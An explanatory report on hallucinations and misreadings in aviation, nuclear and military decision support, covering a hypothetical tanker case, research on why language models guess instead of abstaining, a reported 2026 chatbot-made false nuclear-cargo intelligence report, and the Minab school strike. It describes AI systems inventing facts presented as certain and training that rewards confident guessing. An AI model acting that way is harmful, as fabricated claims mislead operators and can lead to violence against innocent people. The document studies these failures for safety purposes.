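# Hallucinated data in safety-critical systems: misreadings in aviation, nuclear and military decision support

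## How a decision-support system comes to report something false

A decision-support system is software that interprets data or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. Pilots, reactor operators, intelligence analysts and military commanders rely on such systems because nobody can interpret raw radar returns or several hundred plant sensors fast enough without help. Sometimes the system presents a false reading as fact, and the person has to act before anyone can establish that it is false. The outcome then depends on where the error entered, who believed it and what could have exposed it.

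A misreading is any false interpretation of sensor, threat or record data, whether by a person, an AI model or conventional software. A hallucination is a misreading in which an AI model presents as fact something that neither its input nor the world supports. The spring 2026 chatbot report of nuclear cargo aboard a Chinese ship was a hallucination. Many better-documented accidents involved misreadings but no AI, and they are still evidence about how people and machines share judgement.

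### One ship, from radar to decision

In a hypothetical case, a tanker approaches an offshore gas platform on a winter night. The watch officer can radio the ship, call out an armed patrol boat or send ninety workers to the lifeboats, though launching lifeboats in heavy seas can kill people. A decision-support system collects the evidence and presents it to her.

The first stage is the radar, where the antenna measures the tanker's distance and bearing and software calculates its speed from successive measurements. A clock in the radar is running slow, so the tanker appears to be closing at 24 knots when it is making 11. The later stages work correctly but use this incorrect speed.

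Next, an image classifier labels a covered winch on the foredeck as a gun mount. Its developers trained it on daylight photographs, but the platform's camera has supplied a grainy infrared picture. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. A classifier can raise a false alarm, reporting something that is not there, or it can miss something that is. Developers can usually make one of these errors rarer by changing the score at which the software raises an alarm, but the other then becomes more common. How seriously the officer should take an alarm also depends on the base rate, meaning how often armed tankers approach gas platforms, which is almost never.

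The system also looks the ship up in a registry, which lists a company under sanctions as the owner. That company sold the ship two years ago, but nobody updated the platform's copy of the registry.

Sensor fusion combines these sources into one picture. It produces a track for each detected object, which is a running record of the object's position, motion and presumed identity. Fusion can go wrong even when every input is right. If two ships pass close together, for example, the software may attach one ship's transponder signal to the other ship's track. Some newer systems combine images, sound and text in a single model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flaw in one input can spread through such a model. A low-resolution image may hide a small but important object, and the model then tends to fill the gap with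 whatever its training makes likely.

The system then displays the result. The classifier gave "gun mount" a score of 0.61, but the officer's screen has room only for a red icon and the word ARMED. The display therefore omits the uncertainty, without any new error in calculation.

Last, a language model drafts a summary in which an armed tanker with links to a sanctioned company is closing at 24 knots and its crew has ignored two radio calls. Nobody has made any radio calls, but reports about suspicious ships often contain a sentence like that, and the model has produced one.

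Several safeguards could have caught parts of this, but none would have caught all of it. Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way, would expose the radio calls at once because no log entry supports them. It would do little about the speed, which really did come from the radar. For that, the officer needs an independent check, one that does not share the data, method or failure causes of the thing it checks, such as the speed that the tanker's own transponder broadcasts. A second language model reading the same summary would not be independent. A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a system in operation and limits or replaces it when it leaves set bounds, would reject a tanker speed of 60 knots but might well accept one of 24.

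### Four kinds of error

The tanker report contains four false statements, and they differ in what lies behind them.

| Kind of error | In the tanker report | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted measurement | 24 knots instead of 11 | A second sensor with different causes of failure |
| Wrong classification | A winch labelled as a gun mount | The raw picture, or a view from another angle |
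| Outdated record | The former owner listed as the current one | The date of the entry, or a call to the registry |
| Invention by a generative model | Two radio calls that nobody made | A search for the source of each statement |

In the first three rows, an investigator can trace the false statement to a slow clock, a winch or an old entry. The radio calls have no such source, which is why the term "hallucination" is reserved for the fourth kind.

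Usage is looser than this. Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu (2025), in *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems*, count false alarms, misses and wrong predictions as hallucinations alongside fabricated details. Their examples include a threat detector that flags a civilian vehicle and a reconnaissance system that fails to find camouflaged positions. On that usage nearly every mistake by a military AI system is a hallucination, and the word no longer helps anyone choose a remedy. Raising the classifier's alarm threshold would reduce false gun mounts and would have no effect on invented radio calls. (The article's evidence is also thin. It gives no source for its main military incident, a drone that "reportedly" misclassified civilian infrastructure during a 2022 exercise.)

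The border between misclassification and hallucination is not perfectly sharp, because a vision model can do either. A classifier that must pick one label from a fixed list misclassifies when it picks the wrong one. If a model instead writes a free description of the same picture and mentions three armed men who are not in it, it has hallucinated in the strict sense.

The medical term "hallucination" fits these errors poorly. In medicine it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, whereas a language model generates nonfactual content in response to a question (Cossio, 2025, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*). Some researchers prefer "confabulation" for the core case. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support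 them. These answers often contradict one another when someone repeats the question, so repeating it is a simple test, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why language models invent

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This trains it to produce likely text, which is often but not always true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

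Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns this initial training. Suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to it will still generate some, by linking generation to a simpler task: sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. In simplified form the result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate on the sorting task, where half the items are valid and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small.

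The proof uses the model as a sorter that accepts any statement the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement above this threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. A valid statement below the threshold has received too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability must go to false statements.

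The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. No rule predicts a person's birthday, for example, and there are 364 wrong answers for each correct one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions, because the facts that appear once are used to estimate how many never appeared. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Much of what a watch officer or an analyst needs, such as what one ship did on one night, is more like a birthday. But this estimate applies to facts that a model has to recall, so it doesn't give an error rate for summarizing a radar log included in the model's input.

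The second part explains why later training has not removed the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstention (declining to answer when evidence or confidence is too weak) earns zero. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose among models. Human ratings can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

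If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, tested the effect of such penalties on four models with 4,326 factual questions. As a simple precaution, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, although it also cut errors. When the question stated the penalty, the precaution raised every model's score.

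In that experiment, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 and the precaution was not used. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Telling a model that mistakes would be heavily penalized made it abstain more often, but not nearly often enough. These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Most of the researchers behind this account work at OpenAI, which has an interest in partly blaming the field's tests. Other groups' training experiments support the point about incentives. In *KARL* (2026), researchers rewarded models with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, but the models stopped abstaining. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a model that wrote code. The model received 1 for passing basic tests, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for failing,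 and came to abstain on 97.5% of validation tasks. By the arithmetic above, it should have abstained only where its chance of success was below 10%, so either most of the tasks were too hard for it or the training made it abstain too often. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" may avoid both failures. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that they cut wrong answers without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

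It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from a lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment, and proposes a test to do so.

Researchers also dispute whether hallucination is unavoidable. Cossio relays a proof by Xu and colleagues that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof lists the outputs of all such models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output somewhere. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator, which returns "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The disagreement seems to depend on what counts as failure. Xu's proof allows only one correct output per question, so abstention normally counts as an error. On the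 platform, abstention and invention have very different consequences, since the officer can resolve a blank line in the summary with a phone call, but an invented refusal to answer the radio could lead to an armed boat being sent out.

### What current rates measure

The most recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered in part.

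Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate close to 70%. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. A buyer who looks only at accuracy will therefore miss that the most accurate model gives far more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon.

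Results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* do not transfer to a control room or an intelligence cell. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The earlier version had 6,000 questions, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. They do not test whether a model reads a radar track correctly, summarises a plant log faithfully or handles classified reporting that contradicts itself. Research on hallucination is plentiful in medicine, but it does not provide a general rate to borrow either. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

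### Automation bias and the approving officer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine does not report. The watch officer does the first if she acts on the reported gun mount without opening the picture, and the second if she misses a small boat approaching from the other side because her screen is empty there and she never looks. Well-written text probably makes the bias worse. In the 2026 conference paper *AI Safety Under Uncertainty*, Park argues that people save time by accepting a polished AI answer instead of checking it themselves, and that one invented assumption can pass through a chain of automated steps into real operations. Park presents this as analysis of work in progress and reports no experiment; the experimental evidence on automation bias comes from other work.

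Military writers commonly propose keeping a human in the loop, so that a weapon acts only after a person has started the action. Frunzeti and colleagues call this one of the most effective safeguards, but concede that it comes under strain as the volume and speed of information grow. Suppose the officer has forty seconds, the three-part summary and a button marked "approve". She has full authority but can add almost nothing, because everything she knows about the tanker came through the system she is supposed to check. A supervisor who countersigns after reading the same summary adds no information either. The officer's approval is a check only if she has the time and means to consult a source outside that system, and is free to refuse. She has the means here, because she can radio the ship.

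## The chatbot report of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false. An analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which officials discovered only shortly before the operation was due to begin. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources.

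### From a cargo list to a boarding party

According to CNN, a special operations command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. Some outlets, including SC Media in *AI intelligence report falsely identifies weapons on Chinese ship*, say the analyst was from that command too, but CNN attributes only the reporting to it.

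According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which stays close to CNN's wording, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government holdings and concluded that the cargo was nuclear components. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst combined the material and fed it to the chatbot. An investigator would want to know which account is right, because if the chatbot searched the databases itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind its answer. An analyst who had selected the intercepts could have checked the answer against them.

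The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent out the report, which circulated across the US military. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. (Some retellings attribute all three claims to all four sources.) Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation.

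CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either. Perfil also reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies, but it is unclear what made them look. The reason would show whether a safeguard such as a scheduled review worked, though very late, or whether the military was lucky that one officer had doubts.

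One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The US government could confirm or refute the claim about the cargo. Whether the intelligence almost started a war depends on how China would have reacted to a boarding, which nobody can establish from the public evidence.

It is also unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It may have attributed a nuclear purpose to ordinary industrial goods, matched an intercept to the wrong shipment, or made up an item that no document listed. All three would be hallucinations, but a checker would have to look in a different place for each.

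### What officials have said since

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, also did not comment at first, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and neither confirmed nor denied the episode.

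Within two days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators had asked for investigations. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons hold their party's senior seats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense spending panels. In a letter, they asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to this case, to the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and to any similar cases not yet public, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The letter is weak corroboration because the senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination" and cited public reports. The material they released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. As of late October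 2026, no inspector general is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the ship report.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times responded by quoting academics. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's advantages for the US military become risks when speed comes before verification.

### What the standard format took away

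In the chat window, the analyst could see that the nuclear claim was a chatbot's answer and what question had prompted it, and could have asked for a source or repeated the question. The people who received the finished report saw none of this. They saw the kind of document that, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only during the late check, so either the report had no label disclosing it or nobody noticed the label.

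Readers of an ordinary intelligence report assume that a person has read the documents, weighed them and is ready to defend the conclusion. This assumption is usually reasonable, because no commander has time to redo the analysis behind every report. In this case it was wrong, and the readers had no way to tell. Automation bias usually refers to excessive trust in a machine, but these readers may not have known that they were trusting one, so training them to be wary of chatbots would not have helped.

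The second pass through a model may also have changed the content. Intelligence reports favor short, declarative sentences, and a model that rewrites "these parts could be consistent with enrichment" in that style can easily produce "the parts are for enrichment". It is unknown whether this happened to the ship report. The model had no new information about the cargo, so its formatting was not an independent check.

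Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is, since several briefings may have copied it from the same report. Similarly, an opinion article summarized in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that US agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models, so several assessments may agree only because they share an error. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies" of commercial ones, which makes this more plausible.

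Experiments with news headlines suggest that labeling the report as partly written by AI would only partly solve the problem. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, with about a third of the effect of a label calling the headline false. Intelligence officers may react differently from the public, but a label that makes readers slightly more doubtful of everything does not help them find the false sentence. It will be even less informative once most analysts use AI for drafting.

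A better label would apply to each claim and distinguish AI wording from AI conclusions. "A language model corrected the grammar" and "a language model identified the cargo, and no analyst has confirmed it" call for very different reactions. The label would also have to stay with a claim copied into a briefing slide, which a line at the top of the original document would not do.

### Why the military wanted the tools quickly

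In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. Hegseth promoted it as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyze video and images, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The first two uses resemble what the analyst did, but nobody has established that the analyst used GenAI.mil, and it may have been another tool. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February for SpaceXAI's Grok and partnerships in May with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon, though the May agreements may have come too late for the analyst to have used tools from them.

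Hegseth's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, issued in January 2026, calls for putting leading American models "directly in the hands of" three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports the department's statement that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had written tens of millions of prompts. The Pentagon's chief technology officer later claimed 1.5 million users in June, up from 80,000 in December. These figures count the people who tried the platform but don't measure how carefully they checked its answers.

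Supporters of rapid adoption argue that AI lets commanders choose targets and move forces sooner, and that the United States must not be behind if it ever has to fight China. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* attributes this position to US officials. On this view, delay also causes casualties, though less visible ones, and the strategy memo accordingly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The Cipher Brief cites the 2026 US threat assessment, which describes a coordinated Chinese effort to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

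Some evidence supports the argument. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024, for purposes that included intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the military wants to buy, which is not necessarily what works. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley firm whose AI analysis of fentanyl trafficking found far more than human analysts working alone. However, that project predates the boom in generative AI, and finding more is useful only if most of the findings are correct.

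The argument for speed is stronger for some decisions than for others. An air-defense crew may have seconds to identify an incoming missile, but a cargo ship stays at sea for days. Whoever received the report probably had time to ask how the analyst knew what was in the crates.

Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. There may therefore have been no rule requiring anyone to question the report. Some intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said that AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and one said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere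 in the intelligence community. These are impressions from unnamed people, with no figures to support them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published firmer evidence on 14 October 2026. It surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to estimate rates across the department. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office that oversees them had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026,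 according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires. It is unclear how the Pentagon checks them, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The source compares the practice with a recent case at the consultancy KPMG, which withdrew a report on business uses of AI after the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors and false claims in the report's case studies.

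### One manifest entry and five ways to check it

The real manifest is secret, so this example uses an invented one. Line 41 reads "vacuum pumps and fittings, 12 crates, 3,800 kg", and the buyer is a food-processing company. Food plants use vacuum pumps for freeze-drying, but chip factories and uranium-enrichment plants also use them. The intelligence files also contain an intercepted call about a nuclear program's front company, whose name differs from the buyer's by one word.

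A chatbot with access to both writes, "The ship is carrying twelve crates of vacuum pumps built for uranium enrichment, bought by a front company for the nuclear program." The crates are real, but the claim that the pumps were built for enrichment has no source, and the source for the front company is about someone else.

US intelligence agencies already have sourcing rules. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the sources of a finished analysis and describe how good those sources are. Directive 203 requires them to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. An editor applying both would ask where the enrichment claim came from, and the analyst would have no answer. But the directives govern finished analysis, and it is not public whether the ship report counted as that or as raw reporting, which follows different rules.

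No published test seems to measure how many false claims these rules stop. The closest evidence is about the rating scale reviewers use to judge whether an analysis meets the standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) found that reviewers working alone did not apply the scale reliably and that combining several reviewers' ratings helped. Even without AI, analysts can also draw the wrong conclusion from good sources. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges. The tubes were real and the agencies had documents about them, but Iraq was using them for rockets.

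To trace each claim, a checker splits the text into single claims, looks for evidence on each, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, did this with biographies written by ChatGPT and found support in Wikipedia for only 58% of the claims. A model can also do the tracing. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) had one check about 16,000 claims with web searches, and it agreed with human annotators on 72%. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with the model in 76.

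Tracing each claim to its source rules out the enrichment claim, since no document mentions the pumps' purpose. The front company error is harder to catch because a hurried checker, human or machine, will find an intercept about a front company and accept the claim. Only someone who compares the two names letter by letter will notice the mistake.

In retrieval with citations, the system first searches a set of documents, and the model then answers from the passages it finds, citing one for each statement. Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that work this way (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, counting answers that cited a real source that did not support them. The tests date from 2024, so current tools may well do better.

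With line 41, retrieval could make matters worse. The front-company claim would cite a genuine intercept, and a reader would have to open the intercept to discover the problem, which some readers in intelligence work lack the clearance to do. If CNN is right that the chatbot drew on government holdings, the analyst's tool may already have been a retrieval system, and it still got the cargo wrong.

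**Comparing repeated answers.** Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the simple test of repeating a question into a measurement. They sampled several answers to each question, had a model group those that meant the same thing, and calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is, in the simplest version, the share of answers in group i. If all the answers agree, H is zero. The more they scatter, the higher it gets.

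Suppose the operator asks the chatbot ten times what the pumps are for. Four answers say enrichment, three say freeze-drying, two say chip manufacture, and one says that the manifest doesn't specify. H is then about 1.28, against a maximum of 2.30 for ten different answers, so an alarm set at 1 would go off. But when the operator asks who the buyer is, all ten answers name the front company, because the model reads the same misleading intercept each time. H is then zero, and the false claim looks as certain as the count of twelve crates.

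Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and models. For a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the method assigned higher entropy to the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler entropy measure that did not group answers by meaning reached 69%. The researchers say the method targets arbitrary errors and will not find those a model makes consistently. The models tested were fairly small and dated from 2023.

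The last option is to let the system abstain, for example when fewer than nine of ten samples agree. It would then write that the manifest lists vacuum pumps but doesn't give their purpose. An officer could ask the port of loading for a model number or look for photographs of the crates. The claim about the front company would still pass this check, because all ten samples agreed on it.

Models are poor at noticing that their documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's open model Gemma on questions with and without accompanying text. Gemma answered 10.2% of them wrongly with no text, and 66.1% wrongly with text that was on the subject but insufficient to settle the question, mostly because it stopped declining to answer. Intercepts closely related to the ship in question, but not about it, are this kind of text. Setting a stricter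 threshold for answering also carries a risk, because analysts will stop using a system that declines too often.

Repeated sampling and abstention therefore miss the error about the front company. Sourcing rules, tracing and citations miss it too if people only confirm that a source exists. To catch it, an analyst has to open the intercept and compare the company name there with the one on the manifest, which would take a few minutes if done before the report goes out.

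## The Minab school strike, February 2026: an outdated record in a targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during school hours. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US records listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

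The target's listing came from a database that people maintain, and it was probably correct when someone first entered it. Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled system, later took in the record and helped move it towards a strike. AI's role here differed from its role in the false report about the Chinese ship, and no public evidence shows that a model invented the target. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most public information about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN.

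### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images, analyzed by Amnesty International, in which a wall separating the school from the base first appears between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report carried in the Los Angeles Times, dates the completed walls and separate entrances to 2017 or earlier. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. These images were commercially available, and the school operated openly.

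In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The building came up for review several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

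The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office wrote of its "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years late, and MIDB is still authoritative under military doctrine revised in April 2026. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which name places the military must not hit. If MIDB recorded the school as a naval facility, the school was probably missing from those lists.

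The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used imagery that hadn't been updated for seven years. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the wall and the painted playground were already there. Old imagery can't be the whole explanation in that case, because the analyst saw the change at about that time. Later reviewers may have confirmed the building's position and assumed its listed purpose was correct, though no published account describes what their reviews involved.

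As the war approached, US Central Command (Centcom) gave the Revolutionary Guard's navy a high priority. Staff fed the Minab record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. The lowest is an early April count by Minab's prosecutor, reported in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). It consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International gives the same total. The investigative outlet Drop Site News reports at least 156 deaths, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

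Other counts are higher:

- **More than 165:** ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), in June.
- **168:** Iran's Press TV, which includes 123 children in the total, as relayed in Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said "more than 168" in March, according to UN News (2026).
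- **175:** the International Commission of Jurists (2026), as a minimum, in March, and Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* in November.
- **182:** the sum of the "at least" 168 children and 14 teachers that Straight Arrow News attributes to Iranian state media. The outlet may have taken the total of 168 for the number of children.

In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, but by September it had revised the figure to more than 150, including at least 123 children. Accounts also differ on how many of the dead were girls. The UN mission's chair said the vast majority were, whereas the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed.

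### What Maven did and did not do

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) traces the system back to 2017, when the Pentagon wanted software to find objects in drone video because the people watching it could not keep up. The project grew into Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. An operator can click a point on its digital map of the battlefield and use the coordinates for targeting. Every US combatant command now has the system.

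Maven combines more than 150 data inputs (Manson says 179), including imagery, intercepted signals and some open-source material. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets and assessing how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

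The role of the language model inside Maven is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says that language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding the targets through computer vision. The military also hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so someone may have confused targets suggested with targets struck. In either case, the Minab record already existed, so a model could have ranked it or passed it along without inventing anything.

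Nothing public suggests that Maven compared the site's listed purpose with its current appearance. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel nevertheless expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear where this expectation came from, but it invites automation bias. If Maven did not check for old records, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the Minab record was current, but it would have reassured staff who believed that Maven did check.

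A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

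Palantir is probably right about the origin of the error, since the false label was in a government database. Its second claim is harder to assess while the investigation remains secret. Software that does exactly what its contract requires can still mislead users who believe it does more. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, and some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters. It would help to know whether anyone there told the staff which checks Maven did not make.

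### Haste, staff cuts and warnings about old records

Investigators described an accumulation of smaller decisions, only some of which involved AI. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is roughly one every 86 seconds. Officials said the order shortened the time for finalizing the list. A ship's crew may have only minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, but this building had stood in the same place for years. Haste helps to explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why the record was still wrong after seven years in which people had time to correct it.

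Doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. This step was the most likely to bring up the 2019 remark. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

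Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to limit civilian harm. The Biden administration had expanded them after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in a case of mistaken identity. Hegseth's cuts removed roughly 90% of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people, and reduced Centcom's team from ten to one. Officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News.

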